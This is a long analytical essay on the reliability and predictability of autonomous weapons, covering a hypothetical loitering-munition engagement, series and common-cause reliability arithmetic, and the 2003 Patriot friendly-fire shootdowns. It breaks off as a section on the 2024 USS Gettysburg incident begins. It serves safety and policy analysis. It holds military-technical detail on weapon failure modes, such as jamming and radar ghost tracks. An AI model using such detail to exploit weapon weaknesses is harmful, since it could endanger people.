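# Reliability and Predictability of Autonomous Weapons as Coupled Systems

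## What an autonomous weapon is made of, and why its parts fail together

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Hall (2017), in *Autonomous Weapons Systems Safety*, notes that the US military has for decades had defensive systems that use lethal force on their own, such as the Phalanx gun that protects ships from missiles. Newer systems may include cameras, software trained on examples, satellite navigation and radio links to other machines. The people who field such a weapon need to know how often it will do its job and what it will do when it doesn't. They cannot work this out by examining the parts one at a time, because each part depends on the output of another.

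The definition above is close to the Pentagon's. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) quotes the official definition of an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an ...". This definition includes weapons that an operator can override. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only the targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has picked.

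Diplomats in Geneva describe these weapons in a similar way. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft by the UN's expert group on lethal autonomous weapons, describes "a functionally integrated combination" of weapons and technological components that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator's intervention. By June 2026, according to the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026), the draft applied the words "functionally integrated" to the components. The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, as its chair told a preparatory meeting for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. In a session that the United Nations transcribed, the chair explained that the description depends on what a system can do, regardless of what its designers intended. The word "combination" matters for reliability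 because combined parts can fail in ways that none of them could alone.

Some of the software in that assembly follows rules that engineers wrote, and some may be a learned component, meaning software whose behaviour engineers fitted to data. Autonomy does not require learning, because fixed rules can handle some tasks, such as homing on a radar signal. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* gives the example of the Israeli Harpy drone, which by the early 1990s could detect and attack radar transmitters and so arguably met the Pentagon's definition.

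### One engagement, stage by stage

A loitering munition is a small drone that carries a warhead, circles over an area and then dives on a target. In this example, a commander has sent one to attack armoured vehicles in a square of countryside ten kilometres across. The drone and its numbers are invented, but the division of labour is typical.

The first stage is sensing, in which a camera captures perhaps thirty images a second and passes each one on with a time stamp and the camera's pointing angle. All later stages depend on this data for their information about the scene. If the lens fogs or the camera mount slips by a degree, the images still arrive on time and in the right format.

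The recognition stage is the most likely to use a learned component, usually a neural network, which is a very large adjustable formula that engineers have fitted to labelled pictures. For each object in an image, the network outputs a box around it, a label and a score, such as "armoured vehicle, 0.91". It depends on the camera delivering images that resemble the ones in its training, and a difference between the two is called distribution shift. It also picks from a fixed list of labels. If combine harvesters are not on the list, the network will either miss a harvester or give it the nearest available label. Later stages receive only the label, the box and the score, without the picture.

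Tracking joins the boxes from successive images into a track, the running record of one object's position, speed and assigned identity. Against aircraft, that identity may rest partly on identification friend or foe, a radio query that a friendly aircraft's transponder answers with a code. The tracker normally uses fixed mathematics to predict where the object will appear next, then corrects the prediction with each new detection. The usual mathematics treats errors in successive detections as random and unrelated, but a network that mistakes the harvester for a tank in one image will probably do so in the next thirty, because they show the same harvester from nearly the same angle. Requiring five detections in a row may therefore add little protection. If each detection had an independent one-in-ten chance of being wrong, all five would be wrong once in 100,000 times, but for one harvester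 seen from one angle the true figure may be close to one in ten.

Navigation estimates the drone's position and heading from satellite signals and motion sensors. Several other stages use this information, so navigation is not just one step in a sequence. The tracker uses it to convert a point in the image into a map location, the decision logic uses it to check that the location is inside the commander's square, and the autopilot uses it to fly. A heading error of one degree shifts the calculated position of a target two kilometres away by about 35 metres, and the same error affects all three stages at once.

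The radio link brings in orders, any abort command, and sometimes tracks from other machines. The components that use these messages need them to be recent, and both ends must share a clock and a coordinate system. If a track is two seconds old, a vehicle moving at 15 metres per second is now 30 metres from the position it gives. Engineers also have to decide beforehand whether the drone should carry on, circle or go home if the link goes silent. Hall considers a harder case, in which an enemy jams the sensors and the link together, and asks whether the machine would have enough good data left either to act or to report back.

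Decision logic is typically a short list of written rules. The label must be on the approved list, the score above a threshold, the location inside the square, and the time inside the permitted window, and no abort order can have been received. These rules contain most of the human decisions. The commander chose the square and the window, and someone else chose the threshold, possibly years earlier in an office. That person relied on calibration, which is how closely a model's confidence scores match how often it is right. People can also take part in the decision at this point. Anduril markets its Altius drones as able to carry out a whole mission under supervision, but its chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still makes the final decision on a target, as Just Security reports.

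The U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires a weapon to break off an engagement or get further input from an operator if it cannot complete the engagement within the time and area its commander intended. But the weapon checks the area limit using its own estimate of its position, so a drone whose navigation is off by five kilometres can pass the check while attacking something well outside the area.

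Steering turns the track into commands for the motor and control surfaces. It depends on the track being up to date and on the airframe responding as the designers' model predicts. Release is the last stage, in which the fuze arms or, on a larger aircraft, the missile leaves the rail. This stage receives little more than a signal to proceed, and nobody can undo the release.

All eight stages can fit in one small aircraft. Russia's V2U drone, deployed in February 2025, reportedly finds, chooses and attacks targets by itself, even where radio control is impossible. Other weapons spread the stages over several platforms. For example, a radar on one ship may supply data to a missile on another. Separately built and managed systems that work together are called a system of systems. Just Security suggests that autonomy may in future lie less in individual weapons than in networks of them.

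This dependence of one part's behaviour on another part's output or condition is called coupling. US military writing also uses the word for how closely a machine works with its operator. A Pentagon technical assessment quoted by Hall describes a strike aircraft out of radio contact as "loosely coupled" to people in this sense. The aircraft's parts then depend on one another even more heavily, because no person is there to notice when one part's output makes no sense.

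### Reliability is one thing, predictability another

Reliability is the probability that a system does what is required, for a stated time and under stated conditions. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) argues that a reliability claim is meaningful only with a definition of failure, a specified range of operating conditions and documented evidence, and that the evidence stops being valid once the conditions materially change. For a weapon, the definition of failure has to include both missing a tank and hitting a harvester, and a change that makes one rarer may well make the other more common.

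Predictability is how well people can tell in advance what a system will do in given circumstances, including how it will fail. Suppose a heat-seeking munition loses its target in thick fog, and one launch in five fails over a foggy season. The crew knows about the problem and can avoid these failures by not launching in fog. Suppose a second munition fails only once in a thousand launches, but does so by diving on a vehicle that nobody would have expected it to confuse with a tank. The second munition is more reliable (0.999 against 0.80), but its crew cannot avoid the failure because they do not know what triggers it.

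Safety engineers tend to prefer the munition that fails in fog to one that fails less often but unpredictably. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) takes this principle from fields such as aviation and nuclear power and applies it to AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on a computer. The paper treats predictability as one dimension of reliability and measures it separately from success. Across 15 models and two sets of test tasks, it found that gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability. None of those models was steering a weapon, so the numbers do not carry over to weapons. Predictability is still worth measuring separately there, because an average success rate is the same whether the failures cluster in fog or occur anywhere.

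The preference has limits in war. It depends on the crew being able to act on what they know, and a unit under attack may have to launch in fog. An enemy who learns of the weakness can also exploit it by making smoke. The U.S. Department of Defense asks for confidence that weapons will work as anticipated against adversaries who adapt and take countermeasures, and a weapon with a well-understood flaw may not meet that standard if the enemy understands the flaw too.

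### Multiplying the parts

The textbook way to get from parts to whole is the series formula. If a system works only when every one of its n stages works, and the stages fail independently, then

R = R1 × R2 × ... × Rn

where R is the reliability of the whole and R1 to Rn are those of the stages. Five stages at 0.98 each give 0.98 multiplied by itself five times, or about 0.90. A part that fails once in fifty uses sounds respectable, and five of them make a weapon that fails about once in ten. With all eight stages of the loitering munition the figure is about 0.85. To get the eight-stage chain up to 0.99, every stage would need to reach roughly 0.9987.

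The least reliable stage limits the reliability of the whole system. If one stage has a reliability of 0.80 and the other four have 0.98 each, the product is about 0.74, and no improvement to those four can raise it above 0.80. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) similarly notes that the least reliable component of a distributed autonomous system heavily influences overall reliability.

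The formula rests on independence, and independence matters most where designers have added a spare. Suppose they fit two sensors, either of which can do the job, and each fails once in 100 uses. If the failures have nothing to do with each other, both fail together with probability 0.01 × 0.01, once in 10,000 uses. Now let a tenth of each sensor's failures come from a cause that hits both, such as heat, a shared power supply or jamming. The calculation has two terms:

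- The shared cause strikes with probability 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001.
- The remaining failures coincide by chance with probability 0.009 × 0.009 = 0.000081.

Together they come to about 0.00108, or once in about 925 uses. That is almost eleven times the rate given by simple multiplication, even though nine-tenths of each sensor's failures are still independent. Adding a third sensor barely helps if the shared cause disables all three. They would still fail together about once in 1,000 uses, compared with once in a million if their failures were independent. The money for a third sensor would be better spent on finding the shared cause.

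The same calculation applies when the weapon may fire only if both sensors agree, and "failure" means accepting a false target. Requiring agreement reduces the number of wrong attacks, but by far less than it would if the sensors' errors were independent. It also increases the number of missed targets, because a real target is now rejected if either sensor fails to recognize it.

Shared causes of failure can make a series of stages more reliable than multiplying their individual reliabilities suggests. If all five stages failed on the same occasions, the chain would work 98 times in 100, not 90. An engineer who multiplies may therefore underestimate the reliability of the chain and greatly overestimate that of the backups. Pan and colleagues cite recent experiments in which AI agents built on the same model failed together often enough to make multiplying their reliabilities invalid. A swarm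 of fifty drones that share one recognition network would have the same problem, because a vehicle that fools one drone may fool them all.

The formula also omits cases in which every stage does its job but the system still fails, because it counts only the failures of stages. More data on each part will not fix this. Pan and colleagues describe such a case from maintenance work, in which a software assistant retrieves an out-of-date procedure, a language model presents it as current, and a technician follows it. The technician's action is wrong, although no component, taken alone, appears to have failed.

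### Four routes to system failure

A coupled weapon can fail as a whole in at least four ways.

- One stage produces an answer that is wrong but well formed, and the next stage accepts it. The harvester with a tank's label passes every later check, because those checks look at the label.
- A single cause degrades several parts at once, which engineers call a common-cause failure. Jamming that blocks both satellite navigation and the radio link removes the drone's position fix and, in the same moment, the operator's means of calling it off.
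- Two parts each meet their own specification, but the specifications disagree about what passes between them. One program sends altitude above sea level, another reads it as height above the ground, and over a 300-metre plateau the drone is 300 metres lower than its autopilot has it.
- The weapon's own motion changes what its sensors see, and the new view changes its motion, in a feedback loop. A drone banks to follow a vehicle, the bank tilts the camera, the tracker registers the shift in the picture as movement by the vehicle, and the drone banks harder.

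FAS's *Weapons Autonomy* reports that the Pentagon's first directive on autonomous weapons, from 2012, listed causes of failure that include human error, malfunctions, degraded communications, coding errors and cyber attack. All of these can occur in a weapon that runs on fixed rules and has no learned component. Most are only the start of a failure. A coding error, for example, may stay harmless for years, until a neighbouring part begins to rely on the output it corrupts. Hall adds that machines let such errors through because they lack common sense and a general frame of reference against which to measure faulty data. A navigator whose instrument shows a position in the middle of a lake suspects the instrument, but software will do so only if someone anticipated that kind of error.

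### What an opaque component hides

A large neural network is opaque, meaning that neither its users nor its developers can reliably trace how an input leads to an output. Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, distinguish systems that a person could understand given enough time from systems that nobody is in a position to understand, and they put networks trained on large datasets in both groups. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) adds that, in contrast to deterministic software, small changes in the input may produce chaotic changes in the output, and testers cannot cover every condition. This slightly overstates the difference, since testers can rarely cover ordinary software completely either. But an engineer can read the rules written in ordinary software and reason about the cases that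 fall between the tests, which isn't possible with a network because it has no written rules.

That loss affects each of the four routes. To stop a wrong label from reaching later components, a designer would write a check for the likely mistakes, but nobody can list them for an opaque network. Wood and Rebera give the example of a system that flags an unarmed person as a threat. If a human reviews the flag, they look at the video, see no weapon, and take no further action. In an autonomous weapon, the same flag can start an attack, and the users could not have restricted the deployment to prevent it, because they may not know which mistakes are possible or why they happen.

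Sensors that seem independent can fail for the same reason. A camera network and an infrared network may both have learned to respond to the same thing, such as a dust plume behind a vehicle, and nobody can check this by inspecting them. In the two-sensor example, the pair would fail together about once in 200 uses if half of the failures had a common source, compared with once in 10,000 if the failures were independent. Designers can estimate the fraction with a common source only by watching the sensors fail.

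Retraining the network can disrupt its interfaces with other components. The new version outputs the same boxes, labels and scores in the same format, so nothing looks broken, but a score of 0.91 may no longer mean what it did when someone set the firing threshold. Pan and colleagues recommend that engineers document every such change and retest whatever it affects. Wood and Rebera doubt there is always time for this, because a developer who retrains a model every few weeks or months may replace it before anyone has finished reviewing it.

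Feedback loops are perhaps the worst case. With a tracker built on fixed mathematics, a control engineer can often calculate whether a disturbance will die away or grow. There is no comparable formula for how a network's output changes as the view changes. As a drone dives, its camera records views that no one has photographed before, and each view depends partly on the network's previous output.

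An opaque component can still be reliable. A network may well recognise vehicles better than any set of rules a person could write. In *The Black Box, Unlocked*, Holland Michel (2020) asks that military AI do what people expect and do so for intelligible reasons. Long experience with a system might let people predict some of what it does without knowing why. Wood and Rebera also rely on experience, arguing that people with good judgment and a basic knowledge of what a system does can use it responsibly without fully understanding it. That seems right for the munition with the fog problem, whose crew has seen it fail many times. The crew of the munition that fails once in a thousand launches has almost no failures to learn from, and cannot intervene once the munition is out of radio range.

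## Patriot missile batteries that shot down friendly aircraft in Iraq, 2003

The Patriot is a US Army missile system for shooting down aircraft and missiles. During the invasion of Iraq in March and April 2003, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. A US Air Force F-16 also fired on a Patriot battery. The published investigations describe software that sorted objects by criteria people had programmed, and none mentions a learned component. The losses show that a weapon built on fixed rules can fail badly when its radios, crews and neighbouring radars depend on one another.

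### How a battery classified objects and what its crew could override

A battery has a radar, several launchers and a control station, a compartment on a truck where two soldiers sit side by side at screens. A battalion headquarters coordinates several batteries. According to MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005), computers calculate the altitude, speed and trajectory of everything the radar tracks, and the screen shows an icon for each object's presumed type. One icon stands for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar transmissions. A crew that sees one approaching has good reason to think the missile is aimed at them.

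The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the British board of inquiry, describes how the Patriot computer identified anti-radiation missiles. The computer compared an object's flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of an IFF reply, with programmed criteria. These criteria were very broad because engineers had based them on the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide.

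The Patriot system has two operating modes, described in *Patriot Wars* (2017) by John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who began working on Patriot in the late 1970s. In semi-automatic mode, the system launches a missile only if an operator authorises it. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it, which makes it an autonomous weapon system in the sense used here. Operators can also abort a missile in flight. They had very little control between the semi-automatic and automatic settings. Hawley calls automatic mode "mostly an all-or-none operating mode", with few points at which a crew could influence the engagement logic while it ran.

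Engineers had adapted that logic from Safeguard, a 1970s system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, where friendly aircraft fly and targets are much easier to misidentify. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it told units not to use automatic mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War because people can't carry out all the steps of engaging a ballistic missile by hand in the time available.

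A crew could still check an icon by pressing a tab to see whether the object was flying as fast as a missile or as slowly as an aircraft, according to *Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004). Robert Riggs was a Texas television reporter embedded with a Patriot battalion before and during the invasion. It was harder for crews to know when to doubt an icon, because they knew little about how the system arrived at it. The U.S. Army's *Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2003), an internal information paper, rated soldiers' general knowledge of the system's set-up tables, and of their effect on the air battle, as minimal.

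### How IFF works, and why the Tornado did not reply

A device called an interrogator, on the ground or in the air, sends an IFF query to an aircraft's transponder. Of the five IFF modes, the two relevant here are Mode 1, which uses an unencrypted code that all coalition aircraft carried in Iraq, and Mode 4, which is encrypted. A correct reply is good evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but silence is much weaker evidence that it is hostile, because its transponder may be broken or the interrogator may lack the right codes. Too many requests can also overload a transponder, a problem that earlier tests had exposed, according to an Army briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems*.

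In the early hours of 23 March 2003, local time, two Tornados were returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. The second aircraft, ZG710, had just begun descending from about 18,000 feet. A Patriot crew watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles saw the icon for an anti-radiation missile coming directly at them. They interrogated the track, got no answer and fired. The Patriot missile killed both airmen, Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams.

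The board of inquiry found that the Tornado's ordinary descent had met the criteria for an anti-radiation missile. A Mode 4 reply would have prevented that classification, so the board investigated why none came. Ground crew had checked Mode 4 before the engines started, and it worked. A British missile unit that regularly tested departing aircraft also reported no fault. Yet the board found no firm evidence that ZG710 had answered any interrogation during the mission. It thought a power supply failure was the most likely explanation, and learned that some such failures produced no warning in the cockpit.

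The navigator had checked the switches at the right times, and the board concluded that he had not turned the transponder off. Procedures existed for flying home with a failed transponder, but the crew had no reason to use them because they did not know theirs had failed.

Mode 1 was also unavailable because the battery had not loaded the codes. Its communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so it could reach battalion headquarters only by radio relay through a neighbouring battery. The board thought this might have made the codes harder to obtain, but concluded only that their absence made the accident more likely. If the Tornado's power supply had indeed failed, the aircraft might not have responded in Mode 1 even with the codes loaded in the battery.

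Because the equipment was missing, the crew also lacked the wider picture of the airspace, which would probably have let them recognise a friendly aircraft even if its IFF was not working. One late shipment thus weakened two safeguards at once, a common-cause failure. Two checks inside the control station also relied on the same evidence, the lack of an IFF reply. The computer had already taken it into account when classifying the track, so when the crew interrogated the track and got no reply, they may have felt that a second test had confirmed the first.

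The board says the crew had about one minute to decide, while Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, says it had under ten seconds. According to the board, waiting would probably have saved the aircraft, because its flight path was about to change and the system would then have reclassified it.

The board also lists "autonomous" operation of the battery as a contributory factor, by which it means that the battery was working apart from its headquarters. People decided to fire, following their rules of engagement. Other people had chosen the broad criteria, and planners had written the return route without considering where the Patriot batteries were. The transponder was the only component known to have broken. McCarthy (2013), in *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention*, a thesis on this accident, argues that an inquiry into such a loss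 should concentrate on how the components interacted rather than on which ones failed.

### The F-16 and the F/A-18

The next incident came a day later, about 30 miles south of Najaf. *Patriots Aim at Friendly Forces* (2003), quoting the Washington Post, reports that a Patriot radar locked on to an F-16, which destroyed the radar dish with an anti-radiation missile. The crew in Kuwait had thought they were facing this type of missile. Nobody was hurt in the incident near Najaf.

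Government Executive adds that the Patriot's crew had reportedly left it on automatic while they took cover, and that the radar had identified the aircraft as a foe. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, describes the incident from the pilot's point of view, as an attack on what appeared to be an enemy missile battery. The two accounts can both be true, because a pilot whose instruments show a missile radar locking on has seconds to respond and little reason to suspect an ally.

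After the Tornado loss, commanders had let batteries stay in automatic mode but required them to keep their launchers on standby, so that nothing would fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. According to Hawley, commanders apparently wanted a second look before each engagement.

The safeguard failed on 2 April, when a ballistic missile appeared on Patriot screens just after midnight while Lieutenant Nathan White was flying his F/A-18 over south-central Iraq. Riggs's Army sources told him that several batteries were tracking the missile, and that the computers had calculated that it came from Iraq and would hit a battery called Echo. The tactical director at battalion headquarters gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready". According to Hawley, the director only wanted to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, so the first launcher to become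 ready fired at once. Two missiles were launched before anyone could check the target's speed.

Automatic mode was meant to save seconds and standby to add a human check, and each made sense on its own. Together, they meant that an order to prepare caused the batteries to fire. The director either did not know the batteries' mode or forgot it under pressure. An Army board recommended a reprimand for failing to abort the missiles in flight. Hawley considers this unfair because the recommendation was made with hindsight and the crew had done what the Army trained it to do.

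Accounts differ on what the radars had detected. Hawley writes that there was no ballistic missile, only a false track that investigators later attributed to electromagnetic interference. The Patriot's newer interceptor, the PAC-3, carries its own radar and destroys its target by hitting it. In his account, the interceptor flew to where the ballistic missile should have been, searched, and found White's jet. According to US Central Command's summary, as reported in NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, two batteries instead misidentified the jet itself as a missile, and soldiers violated launch procedures. The summary gives no cause for the misidentification. Riggs reports that the battalion's data recorders were out of order, so nobody can replay what the screens showed.

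Crews did not always fire on this kind of false track. White's lead aircraft also changed to a ballistic missile on the screen of Alpha Battery, about 100 miles further south. Officers there had orders to launch, but they had more time than Echo's crew, examined the flight data and did not fire. The next day, Echo's screen showed fifteen ballistic missiles at once while the battery was out of contact with headquarters. Its officers had authority to shoot but held fire because they no longer trusted the system.

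### Postol's hypothesis about the false tracks

Theodore Postol, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, hypothesized in *An Informed Guess About Why Patriot Fired Upon Friendly Aircraft* that Patriot radars had interfered with one another.

A radar measures distance by timing. It sends out a pulse, waits for the echo, multiplies the delay by the speed of light and halves the result, because the pulse has travelled out and back. Suppose two similar radars in the same operating mode illuminate one aircraft. Radar A receives its own echo and then, slightly later, a pulse from radar B that has also bounced off the aircraft. If A's processor treats the late arrival as another of its own echoes, it registers a second object in the same direction but further away. The extra length of the path is

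dL = c dt + dR

where c is the speed of light, dt is the delay between the two radars' pulses and dR is the difference in the distances that the pulses travel. The false object, or ghost, appears dL/2 beyond the aircraft. In Postol's example the second pulse arrives 0.1 milliseconds late. Light covers 30 kilometres in that time, so the ghost is 15 kilometres further out.

The ghost is also higher than the aircraft, because the radar beam slants upwards, and the ghost's speed and direction differ from the aircraft's. For example, a jet might fly directly away from the radar at 250 metres per second and a constant altitude of 10 kilometres. If the delay stays fixed, the ghost is 20.6 kilometres up when the jet is 10 kilometres away along the ground, and 17.9 kilometres up 25 seconds later. The ghost therefore falls at about 110 metres per second and travels about 40 per cent faster than the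 jet. That is still slow for a ballistic missile, but Postol's slides show that with certain aircraft altitudes and distances between radars, the ghost closely matches the altitude, speed and descent of a short-range Iraqi missile.

Several observations fit the hypothesis. Hawley mentions electromagnetic interference, though he doesn't say where it came from. Soldiers told Riggs that they had never seen such ghosts before operating in Kuwait, where batteries stood unusually close together. John Pike of the think tank GlobalSecurity.org told MIT Technology Review that the Army had never planned to run so many near one another. An on-site trainer from Raytheon, which makes the Patriot, could not reproduce the false tracks on the equipment. That would make sense if the tracks appeared only when a second radar was operating, but also if they had some other cause.

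Other evidence weakens the ghost-track explanation or leaves it unresolved. Postol had to estimate where the batteries were. Riggs's sources say that several batteries agreed on one track, but two radars would usually place their ghosts at different points in the sky because each measures the delay from its own pulse. Agreement would require a further fault, such as software that merged separate ghosts into a single track. The Tornado's descent and silent transponder account for its classification without a ghost.

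If Postol is right, the apparent corroboration on 2 April did very little to confirm the track, because the presence of several radars caused the track in the first place. A crew would naturally take a track that several radars share as well confirmed.

### The three shortfalls

The Defense Science Board published an unclassified summary of its findings in January 2005. Its task force identified three shortfalls.

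- Mode 4 IFF "performed very poorly". Training exercises had shown this many times, and the task force was puzzled that nobody had mustered the resolve to fix it.
- Air defence systems did not share what they knew. Patriot batteries, AWACS radar aircraft and Aegis warships lacked the communication links, and the ability to match one another's tracks, that would have given them a common picture. Shared air defence data failed again at sea in 2024, when the cruiser USS Gettysburg attacked two US Navy jets.
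- Patriot's operation was largely automatic, and the Army had trained operators to trust the software. This suited a heavy missile attack and was a poor match for the war in Iraq.

These shortfalls made one another worse. If IFF fails, a crew can still use the shared air picture to recognise a friendly aircraft. Without that picture, the last safeguard is an operator who questions how the display classifies an aircraft, and the Army had trained its operators not to question it.

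Ding (2024) attributes the shootdowns to an earlier problem, a disconnect between the Army's users and the contractors who wrote the software. Hawley's work supports part of this. He found that designers had left operators to handle whatever the system could not, without working out what that would be or whether people could do it. But he also holds Army trainers and commanders responsible, and better contact with contractors would not have delivered the communications equipment to Kuwait on time.

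### Why rare errors produced so many wrong "missiles"

Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the war, and Patriots engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles. Suppose the system recognised every real missile and mistook a friendly aircraft for one on 1 sortie in 10,000. It would then classify about four friendly aircraft as missiles, along with the nine real ones, so nearly a third of its missile classifications would be wrong despite the low error rate.

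| Friendly sorties misclassified | False missiles | Real missiles | Share of "missiles" that are friendly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 41 | 9 | 82% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 4.1 | 9 | 31% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.41 | 9 | 4% |

Statisticians call this the base-rate effect. How far a crew should trust an alarm depends on how common real missiles are, as well as on the detector's accuracy. In the war its designers had in mind, with 900 incoming missiles and 410 friendly sorties, the same classifier, with its error rate of 1 in 10,000, would produce an average of 0.04 false missiles. Only about 1 in 22,000 missile classifications would be wrong. A crew using the same software would be right to fire at every missile icon in that war, but doing so in Iraq would be dangerously wrong.

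The calculation is simplified, because some sorties never came within range of a Patriot and many came within range of several. The Defense Science Board estimated that 60 fire units could have made millions of observations of friendly aircraft, so even a tiny chance of error per observation could lead to a shootdown. Riggs reports hundreds of false missile tracks. If that is right, the true error rate was far higher than 1 in 10,000 sorties, and crews prevented most of the possible losses by holding their fire.

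### Hawley's study and automation bias

In 2004 the general in charge of the Army's air defence centre asked the Army Research Laboratory how crews could stay alert through what he called "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley's team read the investigation reports, interviewed people and watched crews train. US Patriot units had made 11 engagements in the war, of which 9 hit ballistic missiles and 2 (18 per cent) hit friendly aircraft. That percentage is very uncertain because there were so few engagements (the 95 per cent confidence interval is about 2 to 52 per cent), but nobody at the Army disputed that it was unacceptable.

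Hawley's diagnosis was automation bias, which he defines as unwarranted over-reliance on automation. People who over-rely on a system monitor it less carefully and accept its recommendations without thinking. He traces the bias in Patriot crews to training built on rote drills and to a culture of reacting quickly, engaging early and trusting the system without question.

The Army had been warned about Patriot's problems before the war. A series of operational tests had shown that the system's software misclassified tracks. Developers did not fully fix the problem in later upgrades, and crews did not learn about it in training. Testers assumed that operators would compensate for the errors, but nobody tested whether they could. Hawley had also written a paper in 1992 about the dangers of automating air defence. A technical specialist on the Army's investigation later told him that he had predicted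 in it everything that happened to Patriot in Iraq.

Automation bias explains the Tornado shootdown better than the F/A-18 one. The Patriot crew in Kuwait accepted an icon they might have doubted. In the F/A-18 case, on 2 April, the tactical director did hesitate, or at least meant to, but the battery fired anyway because the launcher setting was linked to automatic mode. More sceptical operators would not have fixed that link, though clearer displays or a separate command to fire might have.

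A Patriot battery in Jordan had seen false missile tracks before the invasion, but according to the Army's information paper, sites in the region did not tell one another about such anomalies. Crews elsewhere therefore had to discover for themselves that a missile icon could be wrong.

### The case for automation

A Defense Science Board task force judged Patriot's missile defence in Iraq a substantial success. It found that batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened their assigned areas. Other sensors confirmed eight of the intercepts, and the ninth was a probable success. None of the missiles caused damage or loss of life.

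Critics thought this record made the system look better than it was. In *Patriot Hype, Patriot Reality* (2003), Victoria Samson of the Center for Defense Information pointed out that the Army's own report documented 23 Iraqi launches. But the intercept count was low partly by design, because Patriots do not fire at missiles expected to land harmlessly. Arms Control Today's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited* quotes a military spokesperson who said crews did not fire at six missiles because of their predicted impact areas.

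Hawley does not want to abolish automatic mode. In a mass attack, operators who had to approve each shot could become overwhelmed, and missiles would get through. People also misidentify targets when no automation is involved. CNA (2018), a US research organisation, notes that friendly fire accounted for 17 per cent of US casualties in major combat in Iraq in 2003, and it doubts that a human decision on every shot would remove the risk to civilians. In March 2026, three US F-15Es went down over Kuwait after a Kuwaiti F/A-18 fired on them by mistake, according to Israel National News' *American F-15s were shot down due to mistaken identification*, which cites the Wall Street Journal.

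These points support using automation against the kind of attack it was built for, but they do not justify leaving it on when friendly flights outnumber enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to 1. In the Los Angeles Times article *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing*, Philip Coyle, a former head of Pentagon weapons testing, asked why Patriots were shooting at aircraft at all when the coalition controlled the sky. He wanted much tighter rules of engagement if the system could not tell a plane from a missile.

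### Remedies

After the F/A-18 loss, the Air Force took the quickest remedy and barred the batteries from firing, even in self-defence, unless it approved the specific engagement. The batteries did not fire again during the war. The restriction protected aircraft but gave up much of the missile defence, because ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for anyone to obtain approval. Hawley notes that, by luck, no more missiles came. The restriction was still in place when he wrote in 2017.

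The British inquiry concentrated on the Tornado's silent IFF transponder. It called for research into how the IFF could fail and for closer airspace coordination. The commander who reviewed its report also recommended that every aircraft confirm its IFF with a controller after take-off, and that engineers modify the Tornado so that every type of IFF failure triggered a cockpit warning. By May 2004 the Ministry of Defence was carrying out these recommendations.

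The Defense Science Board recommended that the Pentagon repair Mode 4, set up safe return corridors for aircraft, connect its air defence systems and give operators more control. The U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2004) reported satellite radio for battalion headquarters and better software for classifying objects and matching tracks. The Army also tried a larger command post because it had accepted that two people in a van should no longer make these decisions alone.

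Hawley's team took part in a test in 2006 and still saw simulated shootdowns of friendly aircraft far too often, along with the dropped tracks and lost connections that had led to the real ones. By 2017, he reported, the Army accepted that the system is sometimes wrong and taught crews how to question a classification, but it had not substantially lengthened their training.

The Pentagon's testing office, DOT&E, found similar weaknesses thirteen years after the war. Its *FY16 Army Programs* describes a new version of Patriot with a newer form of IFF (Mode 5) and software to reduce false tracks. In ground tests it sometimes misclassified targets, and a fault in the IFF software made it send too many interrogations. The Army tried to correct the fault with an update. The office still considered operator training inadequate for complex engagements and urged the Army to test Patriot in exercises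 with large numbers of different aircraft. The Army had also postponed until 2021 a flight test against an anti-radiation missile, the type of weapon a Patriot crew had mistaken the Tornado for, because it had no suitable target.

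## USS Gettysburg's attack on two US Navy jets, 2024

After the Patriot shootdowns, the Defense Science Board asked the Pentagon to connect its air defences. US carrier strike groups now have several such connections, but they did not stop the cruiser USS Gettysburg from firing at two F/A-18 Super Hornets on the night of 21–22 December 2024. The jets were returning to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman, which the cruiser was protecting. The first missile destroyed a jet after its two crew members had ejected, and the second narrowly missed.

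The cruiser's captain ordered the attack, so the ship was not operating as an autonomous weapon system in the sense used here. Accounts of the Navy's investigation also mention no learned component. The faults were in radios, IFF equipment and the ship's Aegis weapon system, which automates much of aircraft tracking and missile control.

### The night of the attack

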